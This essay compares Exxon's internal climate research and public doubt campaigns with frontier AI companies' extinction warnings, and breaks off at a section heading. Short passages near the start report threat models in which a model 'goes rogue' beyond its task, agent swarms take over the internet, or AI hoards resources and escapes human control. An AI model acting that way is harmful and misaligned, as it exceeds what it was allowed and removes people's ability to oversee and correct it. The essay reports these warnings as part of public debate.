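# What Oil Companies Hid About Warming and What AI Companies Say About Extinction

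## What is being compared, and in what sense are the roles reversed?

In *Climate Is Looming Over the AI Existential Risk Conversation* (Heatmap, 2026), Robinson Meyer, the executive editor of that climate and energy news site, compares the AI company Anthropic with the oil company Exxon. He starts by describing an unnamed firm that could represent its whole era of American capitalism. Its products are so expensive to make that they have led to new kinds of finance and infrastructure, yet the firm seems quite profitable. Everyone wants the products. Investors, policymakers and economists think American growth depends on having plenty of them, and a Republican president has staked his administration on supplying them. Then one of the firm's researchers becomes convinced that the products will be catastrophic for humanity if their use keeps growing, and tries to warn the executives.

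Meyer turns to Exxon, though a reader in September 2026 would probably have thought of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Exxon's scientists concluded in the late 1970s and early 1980s that the growing use of fossil fuels would heat the planet. One senior scientist there warned that humanity had five to ten years before hard choices about energy might become critical.

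Events of the previous week had prompted the comparison. On September 9 the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher was resigning because the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly. Other researchers at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI publicly backed the warning. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on his personal website asking the whole industry to slow down. The likeness to Exxon fails in this respect, because Exxon's scientists took their warning to their executives while the public heard something else for decades.

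Meyer compares two industries. A few weeks later, Chico Harlan compared the two dangers themselves, a much larger subject, in The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026). How bad warming is and how likely AI is to kill anyone matter here only so far as they bear on what the companies knew, said and did.

### The two products and the warning

Coal, oil and natural gas hold carbon that living things took out of the air millions of years ago. Burning them returns that carbon to the air as carbon dioxide, much of which stays there for centuries. Sunlight passes through carbon dioxide and warms the ground and the sea, which give off infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of this radiation and sends part of it back down. Less heat then leaves the planet than arrives, and the surface warms until the two balance again. Climate scientists measure the imbalance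 as a "forcing", in watts per square metre. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, a study of the company's own forecasts, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes use the standard approximation that the forcing equals 5.35 × ln(C/C₀), where C₀ is the starting concentration of carbon dioxide and C is the later one. A doubling therefore adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, whatever the starting level. Other greenhouse gases add more warming and some other pollutants cool the planet, but these roughly cancel, so carbon dioxide alone gives about the right total. Humans have caused almost all of the warming since the late nineteenth century.

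A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model is a huge set of numbers, which computers adjust over weeks or months, first until the model predicts text well and then until it scores well on tasks graded by people or other programs. The company sells the result as a chatbot, as a service that other firms build into their software, and increasingly as "agents", which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In the essay behind Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei lists AI companies among the risks and says that they control large datacenters, know best how to use their models, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. The models also improve very fast. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier they could hardly produce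 one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the big AI companies. That means the models help to build their successors, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement.

An extinction warning is a public statement that advanced AI could kill all or most people, or permanently take control from them. The best known is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed in 2023. Its single sentence ranks the risk with pandemics and nuclear war, but gives no probability, date or account of how the deaths would happen. SEJ's *AI Could Possibly End Humanity. How Are Humans Supposed to Process That?* (2026) lists a biological attack, a drone war, a nuclear explosion, and a slower route in which AI hoards the world's resources until people go without food, housing or medicine. Veiga's *New warnings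 about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) separates two causes: criminals might use a model to make and spread a deadly disease, or the model might "go rogue", acting beyond the task it was given.

The warnings differ a good deal in what they commit the speaker to. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to make models behave as intended, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre, gave no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Amodei's (2026) most concrete fear, in *We Must Pace the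 Frontier*, is that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, but it need not kill anyone, so on its own it is not an extinction warning. Amodei also claims that the damage would keep growing from there if the models became more powerful without better guardrails.

### Belief, statement and conduct

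In 2015 journalists found internal memos about warming at Exxon, and campaigners have since summed up the case against the company as "Exxon knew". The phrase usually means that the company privately believed its products were dangerous, said otherwise in public, and went on selling them. The accusation depends on what the company said and did, because the knowledge was no offence in itself. Academic and government scientists knew as much as Exxon's did, as Supran and colleagues point out, and no one is suing them.

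A company doesn't hold beliefs as a person does, so "belief" here has to cover what its scientists concluded, what its executives heard from them, and what both wrote when they did not expect outsiders to read it. Scientists and executives may well disagree. At Exxon, researchers raised the alarm with executives. At the AI companies, the most senior people may be the most concerned. The Next Web reports a post by Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, who wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

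What a company says in public depends on its audience. Exxon's scientists published papers in academic journals that accepted human-caused warming, so in one sense the company hid very little from people who read those journals, but most people don't read them. Supran and colleagues report that most public communications by Mobil and by ExxonMobil (Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999) promoted doubt, and this was part of a wider doubt campaign, meaning organised communication to make the science look less certain than it was.

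Conduct is everything a company does with its money and people: what it makes, how fast, how much it spends on making the product safer, and which laws it supports or fights.

Exxon is accused of deception, meaning that its statements did not match its beliefs. If AI leaders mean what they say, that charge does not apply to them. Critics complain instead that their conduct does not match their statements. On the day the extinction statement came out, Goudarzi (2023) asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* why anyone would release and keep improving a technology that frightens them so much, when AI, unlike a tsunami, is something its makers could stop. Both industries also seem to share a third mismatch, between belief and conduct. Warning people about a danger while adding to it is honest, but it does not remove this mismatch or reduce the danger.

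| | Oil companies | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Private belief | Exxon's scientists warned executives from at least 1977 that fossil fuels would warm the planet, perhaps catastrophically | Researchers at Anthropic say that they and their colleagues really do think AI could kill everyone |
| Public statement | Most communications to the general public promoted doubt about the science | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have warned of extinction |
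| Conduct | Went on producing and selling oil and gas | Go on training and selling more capable models |

In the simplest version of the contrast, only the middle row differs. The oil companies denied the danger and the AI companies announce it, but both kept selling. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) gives this some support. It notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive called for a slower one, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market. But each row is a factual claim that could turn out to be wrong.

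The evidence in the row on belief is very unequal. Historians know what Exxon's scientists thought because they have memos that the company never meant to publish. For the AI companies, the table has only employees' social media posts. Hubinger and Marks may be entirely sincere, and it would be odd for so many people to invent the same fear, but they were still writing for the public. Internal AI company memos might show more or less worry than the leaders express publicly.

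Public statements also vary within each industry. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), part of the advocacy group's ratings of AI companies, found that Meta's leaders rarely address extreme risks, and that Mark Zuckerberg and the company's then chief scientist, Yann LeCun, had argued against such fears more strongly than anyone else at a major company. Within Google, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the extinction statement, while chief executive Sundar Pichai has said that the biggest risk could be missing out.

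Conduct is the hardest row to judge, and here Amodei has an argument that no oil executive could make. A barrel of oil releases much the same carbon dioxide whoever sells it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on which safeguards its makers add, how carefully they train and test a model, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If that is right, a careful company that keeps building could leave the world safer than if it had never existed, and "they kept selling" would mean something different for an AI company than for an oil company. Amodei adds that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead, and that it has begun working with outside evaluators who have access like that of employees. Anthropic also now argues for pacing, which means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the growth of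 AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. However, Amodei concedes that a company at the front of the field also speeds the field up, and we can't tell from the company's good intentions whether its care outweighs that acceleration.

On one reading, the public statements differ less than they seem to. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) recalls that American cigarette executives met in December 1953 and chose to respond to bad findings by asking for more research, and that most businesses facing such findings in the twentieth century defended themselves by sowing doubt. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies get the same protection by talking constantly about future risks. On this account, their statements serve the same purpose as the earlier ones, even though they emphasize risk instead of doubt.

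The roles of people outside the industry are also partly reversed. Independent scientists raised the alarm about climate change while the oil industry cast doubt on it, but much of the doubt about AI extinction risk comes from outside the AI industry. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Goudarzi quotes, compared the 2023 statement to shouting about a monster so that no one notices data theft and wasted energy. In September 2026, the Pentagon rejected the extinction warning that AI researchers were backing. The reversal is far from complete, since Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent academics in the field, signed the statement alongside the executives.

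### Timeline, 1959 to December 2026

- 1959: The physicist Edward Teller tells an oil industry meeting in New York that carbon dioxide from fuel could warm the planet.
- 1968: Scientists at the Stanford Research Institute report on carbon dioxide to the American Petroleum Institute (API), the main US oil and gas trade association.
- 1977: By this year Exxon's scientists are warning executives of "potentially catastrophic" warming.
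- 1982: Exxon's research arm circulates a briefing on the greenhouse effect widely among the company's managers.
- 1989: Oil, coal and car companies, among others, form the Global Climate Coalition, which opposes limits on emissions.
- 1998: A group that the API convened drafts a plan to persuade the public that climate science is uncertain.
- 2015: Journalists uncover Exxon's internal memos.
- April 2018: Boulder and two Colorado counties sue Exxon and Suncor over climate costs and misinformation, according to the City of Boulder's *Colorado Supreme Court Advances Historic Boulder Climate Accountability Case*.
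- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign the extinction statement.
- January 2026: The chief executive of Anthropic sets out the dangers at length: Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*.
- September 12, 2026: Amodei calls for pacing.
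- September 29, 2026: Six AI companies sign a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
- October 5, 2026: The US Supreme Court hears the Boulder case, and its ruling could decide the fate of more than two dozen similar claims, according to Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*.
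- November 2026: Amodei outlines a law to govern frontier AI companies.
- December 2026: The Boulder case still awaits a ruling.

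## What did oil companies learn about warming, and how accurate was it?

In 1959 the API and Columbia University's business school held a symposium in New York called Energy and Man. According to Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, more than 300 officials, economists, historians, scientists and industry executives attended. One of the five speakers was Edward Teller, a physicist best known for work on the hydrogen bomb. *Edward Teller's 1959 Warning about Global Warming* (Appell, 2018) reprints the start of his speech, in which he explained how carbon dioxide traps heat. Teller went on to say that a 10 percent rise in the gas would be enough to melt the ice caps and submerge New York. His explanation of the physics was sound, but his forecast was very wrong. Carbon dioxide has risen by about a third since then, and New York has not been submerged.

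In 1965 the API's president, Frank Ikard, told the association's annual meeting what President Johnson's science advisers had found about carbon dioxide. Three years later the API's consultants Elmer Robinson and R. C. Robbins, of the Stanford Research Institute, gave it a review of air pollutants. They called carbon dioxide "the only air pollutant which has been proven to be of global importance" (quoted in Inside Climate News' *CO2's Role in Global Warming Has Been on the Oil Industry's Radar*). They expected it to reach 400 parts per million (ppm) by 2000 and thought the build-up could seriously change the environment worldwide. The actual level was about 370 ppm in 2000 and reached 400 around 2015. Robinson and Robbins also thought that scientists already understood the gas fairly well, but that work on controlling emissions was lacking.

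### Exxon's research, 1977 to 1985

James Black, a scientific adviser in Exxon's products research division, briefed the corporation's management committee in July 1977. That talk had slides but no text, but *The Greenhouse Effect* (Black, 1978) is his write-up of a later version for Frank Turpin, a vice president of Exxon's research company. Black expected carbon dioxide to reach about twice its natural level by 2075 if fuel use grew at 2 percent a year until 2025 and then declined. The best climate model of the time predicted that this would warm most of the earth by 2 to 3 °C and areas near the poles by two or three times as much. Black wrote that some countries would gain and that farming in others might be reduced or destroyed, but that nobody could yet tell which countries these would be.

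Black had done no original research on warming. He drew on recent journals and talks with leading researchers, and he included their disagreements. Several biologists thought that clearing forests had released as much carbon as burning fossil fuels. The climate model kept clouds fixed and treated the ocean as a wet surface that stored no heat.

The five-to-ten-year warning about hard choices on energy comes from this memo. In the talk, Black attributed the window to a working group at a scientific meeting in Austria in February 1978. The group thought the world had five to ten years to establish whether the greenhouse effect was real and serious, so the deadline was for finishing the research rather than for saving the climate. Until then, the group thought limiting fossil fuels would be premature, though governments should not encourage their use.

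Exxon started its own research within months, according to Inside Climate News' *Exxon's Own Research Confirmed Fossil Fuels' Role in Global Warming Decades Ago*. Its most unusual project put instruments aboard a supertanker to measure carbon dioxide in the air and at the sea surface. Exxon wanted to know how much of the gas the oceans absorb, since the rest may stay in the air. In a 1980 plan, Exxon's staff wrote that the research had a commercial purpose because governments might one day limit the burning of fossil fuels. According to *Retired Scientists Tell Congress How Exxon Invested Heavily In Climate Research*, Ed Garvey, a geochemist who worked on the tanker project from 1978 to 1983, told a congressional hearing in 2019 that Exxon dropped it while retreating to its oil business after prices collapsed.

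Steve Knisely, a summer employee at Exxon, wrote *Controlling the CO2 Concentration in the Atmosphere* (1979), which went to R. L. Hirsch, with copies to Black and eight others. Knisely examined how the world's energy supply would have to change to keep carbon dioxide below various levels. He projected that with no limit, the concentration would pass 400 ppm around 2010 and double by about 2050. Keeping it below 440 ppm would require the world to get half of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2010, and coal could never become a major fuel. By 2025, the world would need more non-fossil energy than in the no-limit case, with the difference equal to the output of almost 7,000 large nuclear power plants. Knisely also wrote the often-quoted phrase about "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050", but he presented it as part of the most widely held theory and added that the data behind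 the numbers were weak.

The API also had a carbon dioxide and climate task force from 1979, with members from many of the large oil companies. In February 1980 John Laurmann, an engineer at Stanford, told the group to expect 1 °C of warming by 2005, which people would barely notice. He expected 2.5 °C by 2038, with major economic consequences, and 5 °C by 2067, with catastrophic effects around the world. Laurmann assumed that fuel use would keep growing fast, and warming has been slower than he forecast.

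*Affidavit of Justin Anderson*, which one of ExxonMobil's lawyers filed in Massachusetts in 2020, includes several of the company's later papers. In December 1980, two Exxon researchers, Henry Shaw and Pat McCall, prepared a forecast for a colleague, T. K. Kett. They expected carbon dioxide to double around 2060 and estimated that a doubling would most likely cause 3 °C of warming, give or take 1.5. They thought nobody would be able to measure the warming before 2000, because natural climate variation would hide it. They also said that if the Antarctic ice sheet melted, the sea could rise by about five metres and flood Florida and Washington, but that this would probably take hundreds of years.

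In 1981 an Exxon executive asked the head of research whether the company's projections of fuel use to 2030 were realistic, given the greenhouse problem. A draft reply predicted changes "well short of catastrophic" by 2030. Roger Cohen, who ran a theoretical science laboratory at Exxon, reviewed the draft and agreed about 2030, but thought the projected fuel use might later be catastrophic for a substantial fraction of the world's people.

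Cohen wrote again on September 2, 1982, to A. M. Natkin at Exxon's headquarters, with results from the company's own modelling. Reginald Newell of MIT had argued that evaporation keeps tropical seas from heating up much, which might greatly reduce global warming. Cohen's group tested this by adding the effect to a simple climate model. The tropics warmed less, but the poles warmed more, and the global average still fell within the consensus range of 3 °C plus or minus 1.5.

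Two months later, in November, M. B. Glaser, who managed environmental affairs at Exxon's research company, sent out an internal primer that Exxon's planners had written in April. Glaser (1982), in *CO2 "Greenhouse" Effect*, wrote that the material had gone widely to Exxon management, and that staff could use it in discussions with outsiders but were not to hand it out. The planners expected carbon dioxide to double from its 1979 level around 2090, and wrote that dealing with the problem would require major reductions in fossil fuel use. They also thought that serious trouble was unlikely before the late twenty-first century, and that immediate big changes in energy use would be premature because of the harm to economies.

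Exxon continued its modelling programme with outside partners. Brian Flannery of Exxon and Martin Hoffert of New York University used an energy balance model, which tracks the heat the earth takes in and gives off without simulating winds and storms. Their model included the flow of heat from the surface into the deep ocean, which delays warming. This was the main omission from the model Black had relied on. They published their results in 1985 in a volume for the US Department of Energy.

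Less is publicly documented about other companies. According to historical research cited by Supran and colleagues, the French company Total has known about warming since at least the 1970s, and Shell since at least the 1980s. Total's staff magazine published an article about the danger in 1971. In a confidential report finished in 1988, Shell's researchers warned that by the time anyone could detect the warming, it might be too late for effective countermeasures. They also estimated that Shell's products caused about 4 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Shell may have known earlier, since in 1972 it belonged to the API committee that steered research on air pollutants.

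### One projection, step by step

The 1982 primer contains the only projection that Exxon's scientists seem to have produced entirely on their own. From expected fuel use, they calculated that burning fossil fuels would release 137.5 billion tonnes of carbon between 2000 and 2015. Past measurements suggested that 53.5 percent of it, or 73.6 billion tonnes, would stay in the air. Every 2.12 billion tonnes raises the concentration of carbon dioxide by 1 ppm, so they projected a rise of 34.7 ppm, from 374 ppm in 2000 to 409 ppm in 2015.

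To get from concentration to temperature, they assumed that each doubling adds 3 °C. The figures in the primer follow the usual logarithmic rule, with 1979 as the starting point:

warming = 3.0 × ln(C/337) ÷ ln 2

For 409 ppm the answer is 0.84 °C.

| Year | Projected carbon dioxide (ppm) | Measured at Mauna Loa, Hawaii (ppm) | Projected warming since 1979 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 337 | 337 | 0 |
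| 1990 | 355 | 354 | 0.22 |
| 2000 | 374 | 370 | 0.45 |
| 2015 | 409 | 401 | 0.84 |
| 2050 | 516 | – | 1.84 |

The carbon dioxide figures were very accurate, especially as the planners had to guess more than thirty years of energy use. The projected warming works out at about 0.23 °C per decade, somewhat higher than the actual rate since then, which is a little under 0.2 °C per decade.

The planners assumed that the climate responds at once to added carbon dioxide, which tended to make their projected warming too high. They noted in the primer that the oceans would actually delay the warming by about 20 years. The error would probably have been larger if they had not also left out the extra warming from other greenhouse gases, an omission that partly offset it.

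The same planners trusted their 3 °C figure less than the table suggests. They reasoned that if doubling carbon dioxide added 3 °C, the carbon dioxide already in the air should have caused enough warming, or nearly enough, to stand out from natural swings of about half a degree. Most climatologists did not think they had seen such warming yet, so the planners gave a best estimate of 1.3 to 3.1 °C per doubling, while the accepted range was 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The inference was reasonable, but it relied on the same assumption of an instant response, and it led the planners to predict less warming than outside scientists expected.

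### How the forecasts compare with measured warming

Supran and colleagues tested every such projection they could find. They gathered 32 internal company documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed publications by company scientists from 1982 to 2014. They kept the 12 that gave both future temperatures over time and the carbon dioxide or other forcing that would cause them. Seven were internal memos from 1977 to 1985, and five were publications from 1985 to 2003. Some gave high and low scenarios as well as a central one, which made 16 projections in all. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of these projections, nearly always with academic partners, and copied the other four from outside research.

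For each projection, Supran and colleagues fitted a straight line to the predicted temperatures, from the year of the document to 2019 or the last year the projection covered. They fitted another to the observed temperatures, averaged from five records, and compared the two rates of warming. But a forecaster who understands the climate can still misjudge how much oil and coal people will burn. The researchers therefore ran a second comparison, using the warming each projection implies for a doubling of carbon dioxide, regardless of the fuel use assumed. To calculate this, they divided the warming by the change in forcing and multiplied by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from a doubling.

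The researchers counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Of the 16 projections, 10 passed on the rate of warming, or 63 percent, and 12 passed on warming per doubling. Some of the 16 came from the same graph. When the researchers counted each graph or table only once, 10 of 12 passed on the rate of warming, or 83 percent, and 9 of 12 on warming per doubling. The published range of 63 to 83 percent comes from these two ways of counting. A vague forecast also passes more easily than a precise one. Only three graphs had no error bars, and they included the two that failed on the rate of warming.

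The skill score doesn't have this problem. It compares a forecast with the laziest alternative, which is to predict no warming at all:

skill = 1 − (typical error of the forecast ÷ typical error of predicting no change)

"Typical error" here means the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. A perfect forecast scores 100 percent, one only as accurate as predicting no change scores zero, and a less accurate one scores below zero. If a forecast predicts 0.25 °C of warming per decade and the world warms by 0.20 °C per decade, it scores about 75 percent.

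On the rate of warming, the 16 projections had an average score of 67 percent, and those from the company's own models averaged 72 percent. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues had earlier scored 18 academic and government projections from 1970 to 2007, which averaged 69 percent. The company's projections gave an average warming of 0.20 ± 0.04 °C per decade, and the academic and government projections gave 0.19 ± 0.03 °C. Two projections appear in both groups, but excluding them changes the results very little. Projections by James Hansen, the NASA scientist whose 1988 testimony to Congress made global warming front-page news, scored between 38 and 66 percent, depending on the scenario.

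Individual projections scored well above and below these averages. The graph that Black showed to executives in 1977 scored below zero on both tests because it predicted far too much warming. The primer's projection scored 82 percent on the rate of warming but only 37 percent on warming per doubling, where its assumption of an instant response counted fully against it. The central scenario that Hoffert and Flannery published in 1985 scored highest, at 99 percent. On the rate of warming, the eight published projections averaged about 74 percent and the eight from internal memos about 60, though Black's graph accounts for most of the gap.

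The researchers also checked some narrower predictions. Black had shown executives a government scientist's graph predicting that carbon dioxide would make the earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. He was right to expect warming, though some scientists in the 1970s still expected the planet to cool. Eleven company documents from 1979 to 1985 estimated when people would be able to detect human-caused warming, and the middle estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific climate body, announced a detectable human influence in 1995. Company scientists also estimated how much carbon the world could emit from 2015 to 2100 while holding warming to about 2 °C. Their estimates ranged from 251 to 716 billion tonnes, compared with 442 to 651 billion in recent work. The two ranges are consistent, but the company's was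 so wide that it would have been hard to get wrong.

### Did Exxon "know", and was it a secret?

Anderson reviewed seven documents that the Massachusetts attorney general had quoted in a lawsuit and listed passages that the quotations left out. Some of the corrections are fair. The attorney general said Shaw and McCall had likened the danger to a nuclear holocaust or world famine, but they were reporting a workshop's view that the danger was less significant than either. Anderson also points out that Knisely was a summer employee, and that the 1982 planners did not yet see unambiguous evidence that the earth was warming.

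Other corrections do little to defend the company. Anderson answers the attorney general's use of the word "catastrophic" by quoting Cohen's guess that the effects in 2030 would fall well short of that. But Cohen's remark about catastrophe concerned what might come later, and the delay does not remove the danger. The planners' advice that large changes in energy use would be premature was a judgement about costs and timing, and did not contradict their forecast.

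ExxonMobil has also accused journalists of cherry-picking statements from the record. Supran and Oreskes, who have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against the company, reply that they analysed all the available documents and that the pattern holds throughout. Supran and colleagues found that the company's projections had an average uncertainty of 21 percent, compared with 16 percent for those of independent academics, and that this range excluded zero warming. They conclude that Exxon's scientists did not particularly emphasise uncertainty in their reports to management.

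The companies' numerical projections are better evidence that they understood warming than their written comments, which stressed uncertainty. Black spent much of the 1978 talk on what the models left out. Knisely wrote that only with better research "will we know if a problem truly exists". A reader of these memos at the time would have concluded that warming was likely and perhaps serious, but that the experts still had a lot to settle. Most outside scientists held the same view, and it was about right given the evidence.

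The science was also hardly secret. The 1965 report by President Johnson's science advisers was public. Garvey, Shaw and two colleagues described the tanker instruments in an engineering journal in 1982. Cohen's letter to Natkin that year came with a timetable for presenting the modelling at conferences and submitting it to journals. Cohen wrote that withholding the work would breach Exxon's "ethical credo on honesty and integrity". Company scientists kept publishing for decades. In a statement to Congress, Hoffert (2019) listed papers written with them, including one in *Science* in 2002.

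Outsiders could not see what Exxon's managers had accepted. A reader of the journals in 1982 could learn that doubling carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by about 3 °C. But the reader would not have known that Exxon's planners had used that figure in their own projection, or that they had told managers that preventing the warming would take major cuts in the use of the company's main product. Supran and colleagues also found no sign that ExxonMobil ever told investors or the public about its own scientists' estimate of the limit on future emissions.

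By 1982, Exxon's scientists and many of its managers had a good estimate of the danger and understood its main cause, so it is fair to say that "Exxon knew," as long as this doesn't imply that they were certain or had discovered something other scientists had missed. The stronger complaint is about how Exxon later used that uncertainty. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Confirmed Global Warming Consensus in 1982 with In-House Climate Models*, the company's leaders began arguing in 1989 that climate models were too uncertain to guide important policy decisions, after their own scientists had spent years helping to build them.

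## What did the oil industry tell the public, and did it delay action?

Exxon's staff saw that climate research could also be good publicity. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) quotes a 1978 Exxon memo on the "great public relations value" of the work and a 1980 plan to reach "opinion leaders who are not scientists". By 1988 or 1989, the company's planners wanted to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Supran later told the Senate Budget Committee about a 1989 Exxon memo that recommended saying more about what climate policy would cost.

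For the next twenty years, the oil industry and its allies told Americans that the science was too uncertain to act on and that acting would cost too much. The talk of uncertainty was a campaign to create doubt, but the warnings about cost were not necessarily deceptive, since cutting emissions does cost money. Whether they were deceptive depends largely on how honestly the industry calculated the cost.

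### The Global Climate Coalition

When James Hansen testified to Congress in 1988, American industry had just lost its fight against the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that forced chemical companies to cut the substances that destroy the ozone layer. Other companies did not want the same to happen with carbon dioxide. In June 1989 the National Association of Manufacturers started the Global Climate Coalition, which grew from 16 member organisations to 79 in two years.

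*Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) reconstructs the coalition's history from tax filings, press reports, congressional testimony and a few interviews. Oil and gas organisations made up only about 15 percent of its members on average, while electric utilities and coal, steel and rail companies made up about 45 percent. But all the big oil companies were represented in it through the API from the beginning, and Brulle could not establish who really ran it. The coalition also spent little, reporting $8.3 million between 1994 and 2001, with a peak of just over $2 million in 1997.

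By 1990 the coalition's representatives had settled on the arguments they would repeat to Congress for a decade. They called the science uncertain, predicted economic damage, and insisted that developing countries join any agreement. The coalition also tried to get its publicity out before the scientists did. In 1992 it held a press conference the day before the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, was due to present an assessment. The speakers were two well-known critics, Patrick Michaels and Fred Singer, who argued that there was "essentially no scientific evidence for global warming". At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro that year, the coalition handed out a video claiming that extra carbon dioxide would help crops grow and feed the hungry.

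The coalition then hired the public relations firm of E. Bruce Harrison, who had developed the attack on *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides. Harrison's firm briefed reporters, placed opinion articles and recruited outside experts to vouch for the coalition's position. Brulle thinks the coalition clearly paid some of these spokespeople, but it is less clear whether it paid the contrarian scientists. The evidence is a funding application from Singer, which shows that he asked for money but not that he received any.

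In December 1995 the IPCC concluded that "the balance of evidence" suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. The coalition joined others in publicly accusing Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter behind that conclusion, of deleting references to uncertainty for political reasons and dodging peer review. The IPCC's chair answered the charges in detail, and governments endorsed the report in July 1996. Haroon Kheshgi, Exxon's main climate scientist, had contributed to Santer's chapter.

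The coalition's own scientific advice was much closer to Santer's view than to his attackers'. That same December, Lenny Bernstein, a scientist at Mobil, drafted a primer on climate science for the members. According to Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer*, Bernstein wrote that the basis of the greenhouse effect, and the potential impact of human emissions on climate, was "well established and cannot be denied". He also reviewed contrarians' theories, including those of Michaels and Richard Lindzen, and found them interesting but unconvincing. Before making the primer public, members removed the passages that accepted the consensus and the last five pages, which rebutted the contrarians. The coalition's December bulletin cited Michaels and Lindzen as authorities. The public learned of the draft years later, through lawsuits involving car dealers.

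Brulle says the primer told the coalition that human-driven climate change was an established fact, which is a slight overstatement. Bernstein wrote of a "potential" impact and listed many remaining uncertainties, which the industry could fairly have raised. But the coalition had promoted the contrarians' arguments for years. For example, its 1994 paper, excerpted in Climate Files' *1994 GCC "Issues and Options"*, suggested that changes in the sun could be a dominant cause of climate change. The coalition cut the rebuttal of the contrarians' arguments and kept citing the people who made them, which is hard to explain as scientific caution.

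### The advertorials

Mobil also reached the public without the coalition. It bought an advertorial, a paid advertisement laid out like an opinion piece, in the *New York Times* every Thursday from 1972 to 2001. Each one cost roughly $31,000 in 2016 money and could reach millions of readers. By comparison, the typical peer-reviewed paper by the company's scientists had 21 citations from other researchers.

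In 1997, as governments prepared to negotiate a climate treaty in Kyoto, Mobil told *Times* readers that nobody yet knew "what role man-made greenhouse gases might play in warming the planet". In 2000 the merged ExxonMobil ran "Unsettled Science", which included a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the North Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist who had produced the data, called this use of them "very misleading", because one patch of ocean cannot represent the whole planet. A 1996 advertorial claimed that particles from burning fuel offset the warming from greenhouse gases, an argument Exxon's scientists had found unconvincing in 1985.

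These selections could be unfair, and ExxonMobil made the same complaint about press coverage of its old memos. "Read all of these documents and make up your own mind," the company wrote. In response, Supran and Oreskes compared 187 documents from 1977 to 2014, including the papers and memos that ExxonMobil had offered in its defence.

One of the two researchers read each document for passages about the cause of global warming and sorted the documents by those passages. A passage counted as acknowledging human-caused warming if it stated this or just assumed it, as a paper on removing carbon dioxide might. A passage counted as doubt if it called either the warming or the human role uncertain. The researcher classed documents with both kinds of passage as mixed and those with neither as having no position. As a check, both researchers separately coded 36 randomly chosen documents and agreed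 on the overall position of 89 percent of them.

They also allowed for reasonable doubt, excusing doubts about whether the planet was warming if the document dated from 1990 or earlier, and doubts about the human role if it dated from 1995 or earlier. The IPCC reached its conclusions on the two questions in those years.

| | Documents | Took a position on the cause | Of those, acknowledged human-caused warming | Of all documents, doubted it could be solved at a worthwhile cost |
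|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% | 3% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% | 19% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% | 9% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% | 64% |

Eighty-one percent of the advertorials that took a position on the cause expressed only doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that the company contributed "quietly to the science and loudly to raising doubts about it" and misled the public. They did not accuse it of suppressing research.

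The figure for internal documents is much weaker than it looks. Without the filter, only 17 percent of those with a position simply acknowledge human-caused warming, and 61 percent are mixed. All but two of the internal documents also date from before the IPCC's first report in 1990, while the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004, so the comparison is largely between what Exxon's staff thought in the early 1980s and what readers of the *Times* saw a decade or more later. The journal papers contradict the advertorials too, and they make a better comparison because many appeared in the same years.

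### ExxonMobil's reply, and the reply to that

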